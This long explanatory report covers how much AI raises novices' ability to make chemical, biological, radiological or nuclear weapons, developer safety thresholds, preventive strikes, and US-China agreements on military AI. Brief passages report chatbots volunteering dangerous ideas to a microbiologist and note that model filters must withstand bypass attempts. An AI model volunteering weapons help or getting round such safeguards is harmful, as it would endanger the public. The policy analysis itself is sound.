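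The study's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate across eight sets of computer-based biology problems, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The study was small, with 57 participants, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Even so, the gain is much bigger than any in the laboratory trial.

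One exception was a long problem in virus research, for which Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the most important scientific paper. The group with AI scored 53% and the group without it 58%. AI may have helped on the other problems largely by finding and explaining information, which would be of little use to someone who already had the right paper. This result needs caution because the researchers mistakenly left out part of the instructions.

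High scores are no longer limited to a few companies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares 13 models on a related SecureBio test about human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48% and 61%, above the experts' 31%. On the virology test, Beam tied for third place with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from a Chinese company that usually lets anyone download its models. Once someone has a model on their own computer, its developer can no longer monitor how they use it or refuse their requests.

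### The developers' thresholds

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. Because they define these thresholds differently, two companies could test the same model and reach conclusions that sound opposite.

According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), a model meets Amazon's threshold only if its instruction would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon, and if it adds materially to what public tools provide. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and "CB-2" if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. A model could easily reach CB-1 without coming near Amazon's threshold.

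In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. The card is dated 1 September. Anthropic's earlier statements about CB-1 were less firm. In 2025, according to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, it could not rule out that the model would give help at that level. In July 2026 it said it was treating Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic says the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same protections as Opus 5.

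These are Anthropic's judgements about its own products, and they are hard to compare with the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues counted successes, while Anthropic considers many kinds of test and decides whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. Anthropic has a commercial reason to find its models safe, but it also gains a reputation for care by warning about them. CB-1 does not mean Anthropic has found that beginners using Claude have made anything dangerous.

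The CB-2 decision is less certain, as Anthropic acknowledges. In June it had judged that Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, could give well-resourced attackers significant help, yet it placed that model below CB-2 as well. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold used to describe help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists from the start of a project to the end. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but under the old wording, significant help to well-resourced groups might have been enough to reach CB-2.

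Outsiders can't easily check the decision either. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that this evidence depends on tests that need a lot of human work. Such tests are slow and expensive to repeat, and a company can't publish the details without helping the people it wants to stop.

OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its next models could raise the risk of biological weapons, especially in the hands of people with little scientific training, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level, but that rating is for cybersecurity and does not show whether Astra could help make a pathogen.

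### How well the safeguards hold

For most users, a model's safeguards matter as much as its knowledge. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past these safeguards. But only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stronger protections against this kind of misuse, so the figure mostly describes models that predate those protections.

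More recent complaints come from specialists whom AI companies hire to test their products. David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist, said that one chatbot volunteered dangerous ideas he "hadn't thought to ask" about, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises *New York Times* reporting. The chatbot's developer added safeguards, but Relman thought them inadequate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm.

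Both sides may be right, because a model can combine scattered public facts in a way that alarms an expert and still leave a beginner unable to act on them. The participants in the laboratory trial failed partly because they often couldn't tell which answers were good, while Relman could.

### Design tools and DNA orders

A biological design tool is an AI system trained on genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary text, and it proposes new ones that might do a particular job. Brian Hie, another Stanford researcher, used one called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. He says newer versions can generate proteins that might help treat cancer, but that they could also produce new toxins.

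Design tools mainly help experts, because someone has to know what to ask for, make the result and test it. They are less useful to a person who would struggle to make something already known. They could help a state programme or a very skilled group find something new faster, which is the kind of work CB-2 covers.

AI may also do more of the practical work. OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. If machines can replace trained people, tacit knowledge becomes a weaker barrier. But few people own such a laboratory, and one that takes outside orders can screen its customers and their orders.

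Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can do the same. Many check each order against the sequences of known dangerous organisms, which makes materials harder to get in a way that a chatbot's advice can't undo. Design tools could weaken this check, because a new sequence may function like a dangerous one without resembling it. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could help someone get around screening.

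Sellers could use AI to predict what a sequence does, rather than only what it resembles. They can also verify customers, which works no matter how unusual the order is. Both measures cost money, and a careful seller gains little if a buyer can go to a careless one. That is an argument for government rules, but SFist reports that the Trump administration has cut back some oversight and funding for biological defence.

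### Forty thousand molecules

The best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons dates from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Fabio Urbina and colleagues had software that searched for new medicines while avoiding toxic molecules, and they changed its goal to seek toxicity instead. It generated 40,000 candidates in six hours. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article about AI and biological weapons, still cites that figure.

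The experiment showed that software built for a good purpose can be turned to a bad one with little effort. The researchers made none of the molecules, so the experiment did not show whether they would be as poisonous as the software predicted, or whether anybody could make, store or use them. If a chemist needed a week to make and test each candidate, working through the list would take about 770 years. Better software could pick out the most promising ones, but it would have to predict much more than toxicity correctly.

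Most attackers also don't need new molecules, because chemists have known about very poisonous substances for a century. A chemical weapon doesn't spread from person to person as some diseases do, so an attacker needs a large enough quantity and a way to deliver it. That depends on controlled ingredients, equipment and the ability to work without being poisoned.

A government might have more use for a new molecule, because border officials and chemical companies look for substances on a list. The treaty overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons covers any toxic chemical made as a weapon, even if it is unlisted, but inspectors and customs officers may not recognise a new one.

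### Plans for all four kinds of weapon

Gupta and colleagues, who work mainly at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried to measure uplift for all four classes in the same way. They recruited 527 people with little relevant training. Each played an attacker and wrote a plan using either a search engine or an Amazon model that had not yet been released. Some who started without the model later used it to improve their plans. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

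The researchers counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when the model helped write a plan from scratch and when it helped improve an existing one.

| Class | Expert-level instruction from the model | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
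| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The middle columns cover only the plans made with AI. Two panels, one of scientists and one of specialists in terrorism and crime, made the estimates, and the table shows the lower of the two panels' averages.

Experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level for 69% of the chemical plans, slightly more often than for the radiological ones, yet the chemical plans were not materially better than plans written with a search engine. Good instruction provides no uplift if people could already find much the same information, or if their plans fail for other reasons.

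Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the 23% reflects expert opinion of what was written. A person with a good plan might still be caught, give up or be unable to buy what it requires. Amazon changed the model's training and filters before release, after which the model no longer crossed the researchers' thresholds. That result depends on the filters still working when people try to bypass them.

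An earlier RAND study of biological attack plans had also found no significant benefit from AI, but it involved only 15 teams and used models from 2023.

### Radioactive and fissile material

The hard part of making a radiological weapon is getting enough radioactive material. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources under licence, which makes them far easier to find than the material for a nuclear bomb. This may be why better planning made a difference in Amazon's study. A radiological weapon would do much less damage than a nuclear one. It would probably contaminate an area and cause panic, but kill far fewer people.

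A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Neither occurs naturally in a form that would work in a bomb, so a state has to enrich uranium in a large industrial plant, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the used fuel. That usually takes years and a great deal of money, and other countries may notice. Some of the basic physics has been public for decades, so a chatbot that explains it well removes very little of the difficulty.

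Amazon's study reflects this. The task in its nuclear scenario was to obtain nuclear material and smuggle it across a border, not to plan a bomb, even though the attacker had a budget of $75,000 instead of the $7,500 in the other scenarios. The 8% in the table is therefore an estimate of successful smuggling, and the study can't show whether AI would help somebody who already had the material.

A state that already had reactors or enrichment plants could benefit more from AI. Its engineers might use it to run simulations, find faults in equipment or make up for a shortage of specialists. That could shorten the time to a bomb, which matters to rivals deciding whether to attack the programme before it succeeds. But building and running the plants would still take most of the time. If the plants took five years and design took one, AI that halved the design time would save six months out of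 six years, or nothing if the two were done at the same time.

AI could also help the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that countries aren't secretly diverting nuclear material. Software could sort satellite images and recordings from cameras inside plants, much as Maven sorts drone video. Real violations are rare, so most of the software's alarms would probably be false, as with missile warning. But inspectors can take days or weeks to investigate an alarm, far longer than the minutes a president may have to respond to a missile warning.

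Companies can test whether a model explains nuclear physics or helps with a smuggling plan, but they can't easily test whether it knows how to design a nuclear weapon, because the correct answers are secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear arsenal, has the knowledge to judge such answers. It could hardly publish its findings, so outsiders will probably have to take claims about AI and nuclear weapons largely on trust.

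### The four classes compared

| Class | Main barrier | Measured uplift for novices | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Controlled ingredients, safe production and delivery | No material uplift in written plans | Weak: one study of plans |
| Biological | Laboratory skill and materials | About 1.4 times per laboratory task, but possibly none. Accuracy on computer-based problems about 3.4 times as high | Moderate: a randomised trial, but with 2025 models |
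| Radiological | Enough radioactive material | Material uplift in written plans before Amazon added safeguards | Weak: one study of plans |
| Nuclear | Fissile material | No material uplift in smuggling plans | Very weak: the study did not test weapon design |

Biology deserves the most concern, although the Amazon study found no material uplift there. Biological materials are easier to get than fissile ones, a disease can spread far beyond the place of an attack, and models have quickly improved at the troubleshooting that beginners find hard. Radiological weapons have the clearest positive result in the table, but it comes from a single study, and a successful radiological attack would probably kill fewer people.

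All of these figures are for novices. A state with trained scientists, its own laboratories and legal access to materials has already overcome most of the barriers in the table, so AI would mainly reduce the time and number of specialists it needs. The 1.4 figure from the laboratory trial can't be applied to such a programme, because people who know how to do the work may gain less from instructions and much more from design tools.

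## Could AI-aided weapons programmes invite attack?

States have attacked suspected weapons programmes several times, and in Iraq in 2003 the weapons did not exist. There is no public sign that AI has prompted such an attack. AI could make one more likely by shortening the time a rival needs to build a weapon, or by making a guess about the rival's intentions look like a finding. The risk seems greatest with biological weapons, because a weapons laboratory can look just like a vaccine laboratory. AI could also help show that a country has no weapons programme, but mostly if that country lets inspectors in.

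### Five preventive attacks

| Attack | Public justification | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on the Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Self-defence | Preventive |
| US-led invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Iraq's breach of a ceasefire resolution | Preventive |
| Israel on a suspected reactor, Syria, 2007 | None until 2018 | Preventive |
| Israel, then the United States, on Iran, June 2025 | An imminent threat and a last chance to stop an Iranian bomb | Preventive |
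| Israel and the United States on Iran, February 2026 | Self-defence in a continuing conflict | Preventive |

Supporters have called several of these attacks preemptive. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026), for example, calls the February strikes "preemptive self-defense". But no public evidence shows that any of the targets was about to attack.

In early 2025, American intelligence reports suggested that Iran could turn its uranium into weapon-usable material within days. They also concluded that Iran was at least a year from putting that material in a missile warhead and had not decided to build a bomb (Galbraith, 2025, *United States Bombs Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*). The evidence for an imminent threat was weaker still in 2026. Shortly before the war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was not enriching uranium. In its letter to the United Nations,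 the US argued that any judgement of whether a threat was imminent had to take account of decades of Iranian misconduct. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, by a lawyer who used to help draft such letters, argues that this is unconvincing.

A government could more plausibly argue that it had to attack before its last chance passed. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, quoted by Middle East Eye, says that some lawyers consider an attack imminent if the enemy has the intent and ability to carry it out and the defender has reached its last opportunity to stop it. If AI shortens the path to a weapon, governments will be able to claim a last opportunity more often, and earlier. They would still have to show intent, for which the evidence is usually weakest.

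### Did the attacks delay anything?

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes modestly delayed nuclear programmes. Wartime strikes were less effective, because attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) point out in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that only the Israeli strikes on Iraq and Syria took place in peacetime, so the peacetime finding rests on few cases.

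Historians also dispute what the strike on Iraq achieved. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. According to Reiter's figures, quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), the Iraqi nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of that time, so the raid may not explain all the growth.

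Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor, though a civil war began there four years after the attack. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country with little nuclear technology may give up its programme after an attack, while one that has mastered the whole process may speed it up.

Iran is the best recent test of this. Before the strikes of June 2025, American agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, and two months of war in 2026 did not change that estimate, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May. The first campaign therefore delayed a possible bomb by roughly half a year, while the second apparently added no further delay, partly because American forces concentrated on conventional targets. The killing of Iranian scientists may have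 caused a longer delay than these estimates show.

The attacks also made Iran's nuclear programme harder to monitor. International inspectors have not visited any of the seven sites attacked in June 2025, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. They have lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In November 2026 Iran said that inspections could not resume until the security consequences of the attacks were dealt with. A powerful Iranian clerical body added that the country now had to study leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Lebanon24's *طهران تربط التفتيش النووي بضمانات أمنية.. والوكالة الدولية تحذّر*. A strike meant to remove a danger can therefore leave the attacker knowing less about what remains and give it a new reason to strike again.

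### An ambiguous laboratory

Suppose country A builds a high-security laboratory near its capital. Country B, an old enemy, is watching.

| | What A knows | What B knows |
|---|---|---|
| Germs | It needs them for vaccines | Some of them could be weapons |
| Army funding | It pays for defensive research | The army is paying, for an unknown purpose |
| Computers | They design proteins for medicines | A has bought a lot of chips |
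| A's plans | It has not decided to build a weapon | Nothing certain |
| B's plans | Nothing certain | It would attack if it thought a weapon was close |

Ordinary medical work can easily look like a biological weapons programme. In April 2026 an Israeli strike damaged the Pasteur Institute in Tehran. Israel said its target was a nearby military headquarters, according to Haber.ba's *Stravične slike iz Teherana*. The institute's own list of laboratories, published in ILNA's *تخریب بخشی از زیرساخت های تحقیقاتی انستیتو پاستور در حمله دشمن*, includes ones for plague, tularaemia, anthrax and botulism. A biological weapons programme could use the same laboratories that a public health service needs.

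**Few signs clearly distinguish a biological weapons programme from innocent research.** Suppose B starts with a 10% suspicion that A has a weapons programme, then sees that one of A's laboratories has a feature found in 90% of weapons programmes and 60% of innocent laboratories. B should raise its estimate only to about 14%. If only 5% of innocent laboratories had that feature, B should raise its estimate to about 67%. A secret uranium enrichment plant might be a sign that strong, but a data centre that runs protein software looks like any other.

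A lack of signs makes it just as hard for A to prove that it has no secret weapons programme. If B initially sees a 10% chance that A has one, and an outside search would miss 80% of such programmes, finding nothing lowers B's estimate only to about 8%.

AI could leave a rival less time to respond to a weapons programme. Suppose state A would need 24 months to make a usable weapon, while state B would need six to notice the work and three to prepare a strike. B would have 15 months left to check its evidence or negotiate. If AI cut A's time to 12 months, B would have three. If it cut A's time to eight, B could not respond in time and would have to attack before A had decided to build anything, or rely on deterrence. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that successful strikes came well before a threat was imminent, when international law gives them the least support.

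Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months AI would save a state programme, and testing and delivery would still take time. A strike might also gain B very little, because A could rebuild its laboratory, just as the owner of an AI project could recover from an attack. That should discourage B if its leaders consider what would happen after the first strike.

Software can make an inference look like a finding. B might run its reports through software that rates the site an "82% match" for a weapons laboratory. That number measures how closely the site resembles one, not the probability that A is making weapons, but a minister with a one-page summary could easily confuse the two. Like a missile-warning system, the software would also have few real cases to learn from.

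People made a similar mistake over Iraq without AI. In the late 1990s American intelligence judged that Iraq could have biological weapons, and in October 2002 it concluded that Iraq did have them. A presidential commission found that the 2002 claims "were all wrong", according to its report, published by GPO, the US government's printer. In a passage reproduced by the website 911plus, the commission traced the change in judgment partly to dual-use sites and gaps in Iraq's accounts, but chiefly to reports of mobile laboratories. Those reports came mainly from one informant, code-named Curveball, who was not in Iraq at some of the times he described, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. American contractors also built a copy of the supposed laboratory and found that "it works", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S.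 Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*. This showed that such a laboratory was possible, but not that Iraq had one.

Software could repeat this error by counting one source several times, as it could with missile warnings. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if A has a weapons programme as if it doesn't. One such report should raise B's suspicion from 10% to 25%, and three independent ones should raise it to 75%. If all three came from the same informant, B's suspicion should still be about 25%. Software might detect the common origin faster than a tired analyst if it was designed to check for one.

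### The strikes on Iran's chemical and biological sites

The closest real case suggests that ambiguous research is seldom enough by itself to start a war. American and Israeli strikes in 2026 hit several Iranian institutes with links to chemical or biological work. But Israel said many of these sites mattered for their nuclear or missile work, according to Military Times' *Iran's other would-be WMD program lies in ruins* (2026). Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told Military Times that the chemical and biological side looked like "an afterthought". He thinks Iran wanted to be able to make such weapons quickly if it chose to, but sees no dedicated programme for producing and delivering them.

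Israeli sources describe a more serious threat. Lappin reports in *The lesser-known but real threats posed by Iran’s chemical-weapons program* that Israel deliberately attacked a university chemistry centre and a factory that it said supplied fentanyl for weapons research. Fentanyl is also an ordinary hospital anaesthetic. Both accounts could describe the buildings correctly and still differ on how Iran intended to use them.

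The United States has attacked on this kind of evidence before. In August 1998 it destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, largely because of a soil sample that officials said contained a chemical used to make nerve gas. The officials never produced convincing public proof.

### Who released it?

B has another reason to attack early. If A released a disease secretly, B might never be able to prove it, so A might not fear retaliation.

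Investigators have to establish whether an outbreak was deliberate, then where the germ came from, and then who released it. They interview patients, compare the germ's genes with those of samples from known laboratories, and look for purchases, messages and witnesses. Past investigations have been slow. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed the food handlers, and the commune's role was discovered a year later, after its leader accused his own aides. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not establish the cause until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

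The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people, and some American officials and commentators suspected Iraq. The FBI traced the anthrax to a flask in a US Army laboratory and in 2008 named a scientist there, who had just killed himself, as the culprit. The National Academy of Sciences later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove the source.

AI can help trace an engineered germ to the laboratory that made it, because laboratories have habits in how they assemble DNA. In a public contest that began in 2020, the best programs picked the right laboratory from more than 1,300 about 80% of the time. But those laboratories had shared their designs openly and weren't trying to hide their work. The method can't identify a secret laboratory that isn't in the database, and a natural germ offers little evidence for it to use. Someone could also use similar software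 to make a design look like another country's work, and language models to spread false stories about where the outbreak began.

Even poor attribution may deter some attackers. If a government values a secret attack at 20 and the harm from retaliation at 100, a chance of being identified above 20% makes the attack unattractive. But a victim that is 60% sure who attacked it would have a 40% chance of retaliating against an innocent country. The attacker can expect the victim to hesitate, especially if the threatened response is nuclear.

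### Nuclear answers to biological and chemical attack

Most nuclear-armed states have left themselves room to answer a biological or chemical attack with nuclear weapons.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Its 2022 policy includes deterring a narrow range of very serious non-nuclear attacks |
| Russia | Its 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response to any weapon of mass destruction |
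| Britain | May review its promise to spare non-nuclear states if chemical or biological threats require it |
| France | Would defend its "vital interests", which it does not define |
| China | Promises never to use nuclear weapons first |
| India | Promises no first use, except possibly after a major biological or chemical attack |
| Pakistan | Has not ruled out first use |
| North Korea | A 2022 law allows nuclear use if it judges that an attack with any weapon of mass destruction is imminent |
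| Israel | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |

These threats may deter a state that expects to be identified, though they would do little to deter a terrorist group with no territory. They also carry a risk that Sagan calls the commitment trap. A leader who has threatened nuclear retaliation may feel obliged to carry it out to keep the country's word, even if another response would be wiser.

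North Korea's law is the most worrying of these policies because it allows nuclear use before an attack has happened. If its leaders were in B's position, a wrong judgement about a laboratory could lead them to use nuclear weapons.

### Could better monitoring prevent a strike?

Inspection would help A more than anything B can see from outside. If inspectors would find nothing suspicious at 90% of innocent laboratories but at only 30% of weapons laboratories, a clean visit would lower B's estimate of the chance that A's laboratory makes weapons from 14% to about 5%. AI could make such visits more useful by checking records, orders and samples for inconsistencies. A might still refuse, for fear that B would use the inspectors' notes to choose targets.

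Disease surveillance already uses automated tools, with mixed results. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, a system in Boston that scans news reports, sent one of the first alerts outside China about the pneumonia in Wuhan, rating its seriousness three out of five. ProMED, a service run by human experts, sent a fuller warning about half an hour later. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from people's searches, did much worse in the winter of 2012–13, when its figures were about double the official ones. Early detection can save lives, but it doesn't show whether an outbreak is natural. Years after COVID-19 emerged, American intelligence agencies were still divided about its origin.

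Software has done better at finding objects with a distinctive shape in satellite images. Researchers at the University of Missouri reported in 2017 that it cut a search for Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites from 60 hours to 42 minutes, with about the same accuracy as human experts. This suggests that it could also help find silos or reactors, but it is much less useful for determining what happens inside a laboratory, because the work done there doesn't change how the roof looks.

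In Iran the main difficulty has been inspectors' lack of access, which faster analysis can't make up for. Before the 2025 war Iran had agreed to let inspectors visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but it cancelled the visit when Israel attacked on 13 June. Lebanon24 reports that seventeen months later the inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was.

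## What have states agreed, and would it hold?

The leaders of the United States, Britain, France and China have promised that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. That promise will probably hold, because leaders want to make the decision themselves. Promises about using AI in attack warning, cyber operations and conventional weapons are vaguer, and a government could gain more by breaking them. No treaty specifically limits military AI, and no government has agreed to let a rival inspect how it uses AI.

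### Human control of nuclear weapons

Britain, France and the United States made the broadest promise, in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. Britain and the United States made similar promises in their own defence policies that year.

China's promise was narrower than the 2022 one. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that in November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This agreement covers the decision but not the information behind it. If a president received a software-generated warning of incoming missiles that nobody had checked, that would break the 2022 promise but arguably not the 2024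 one, because the president would still decide.

At first the two governments did little to build on this. China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had followed by early May 2026, according to CNAS (2026). Later that month they met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

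| Date | Whose promise or account | What stays under human control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | Actions critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | China's account of a summit in Washington | AI in general |
| November 2026 | Bessent's account of a meeting in Shenzhen | "Major military actions" |
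| November 2026 | China's account of the same meeting | AI in general |

Russia, which may still have the Perimeter system in service, has joined none of these promises.

### Two accounts of one meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

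The Chinese account is much less specific. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article does not report that Trump agreed, and it does not mention military decisions. Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports the same message, citing Chinese state media.

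Bessent's version is still plausible, because China's defence ministry had already declared in March that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). But only one side has described the commitment in public, so the other could easily interpret it differently later. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

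Bessent's two phrases also lead to different rules. The answers in the table are judgements, because nobody has published definitions.

| Action | If humans must join in any military decision | If only "major" actions need a human |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system launches a nuclear missile by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A commander orders an offensive, then drones choose the targets | Probably forbidden | Perhaps allowed, since a human started it |
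| An AI agent disables a satellite ground station | Forbidden | Unclear |
| A ship's guns automatically shoot down a missile | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| An officer approves 1,000 targets that software proposed | Allowed | Allowed |

Navies have used automatic defences against missiles for decades and are unlikely to give them up, so the narrower rule is probably the one both governments could accept. The ground station is the most troubling case because disabling it could make the victim think a nuclear attack was about to follow, even though the act might kill nobody and so look minor.

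### The declaration of three nuclear powers

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later the same day. They released a declaration with four points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. The full text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI, although Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on it.

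On nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits or timetable. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

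Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the leaders of five nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin soon put his nuclear forces on higher alert. The promise of a dialogue may be worth more, because China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

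The declaration does not replace New START, which expired in February 2026 without a successor. That treaty had limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The expiry removed the legal limit and a ban on interfering with the satellites that each side used to check on the other. AI can help analysts count silos and launchers in satellite images, but the images don't show how many warheads are inside a missile. Without declared numbers, cautious planners on both sides are likely to assume the worst.

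### The wider instruments

Agreements with many members tend to lack the states that matter most here. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had until a conference in November 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. They work by consensus, so any participating government can block a result. They cover weapons that choose their own targets, which leaves out most decision-support software.

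The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. An early version repeated the promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the final one dropped it. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI held its third meeting in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Neither the United States nor China joined that meeting's declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The United States had, however, endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul.

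If every state joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons outright, the question of AI in launch decisions would be irrelevant, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The treaty's members scheduled their first review conference for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Arms control has worked best with objects that are large, slow to build and easy to count. New START allowed each side ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, and at a missile base the inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. If one side had put too many warheads on 10% of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and 20 checks over two years would have had an 88% chance.

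A similar inspection of a drone would prove very little. Whether a drone waits for permission to attack depends on its software, which the owner could replace as soon as the inspectors left. Repeating the inspection wouldn't help if inspectors saw only the software the owner had loaded for each visit.

A government that let inspectors examine its software might reveal weaknesses that an enemy could use. Inspectors would also find it hard to predict how a machine-learning system will behave in untested situations, because the system consists largely of numbers produced by training.

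A promise of human control is even harder to verify because it concerns what people will do in a crisis. Satellites cannot show whether an officer examined the evidence before authorizing an attack.

The history of biological weapons shows how much an unverified promise depends on motive. The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, and the convention had no inspectors to stop it. Governments that see no advantage in an automated launch system will probably behave as the United States did. A government that fears an enemy will kill its leaders before they can give an order has a much stronger reason to cheat.

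### A line for AI incidents

The most concrete US-Chinese agreement dates from the Washington summit of September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, in a fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China confirmed both in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), which makes this agreement firmer than the one Bessent described in November. The White House also said the two governments had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", but Xinhua still called it AI.

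Lonergan points out that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, so she does not count them as arms control. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals more transparent to each other and eased communication. In one such measure, which fits the problem of cyber intrusions very well, the United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1971 to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile-warning systems. A US-Chinese version would at least give both governments an agreed reason to call each other when they saw such signs.

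It is less clear what else they should report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

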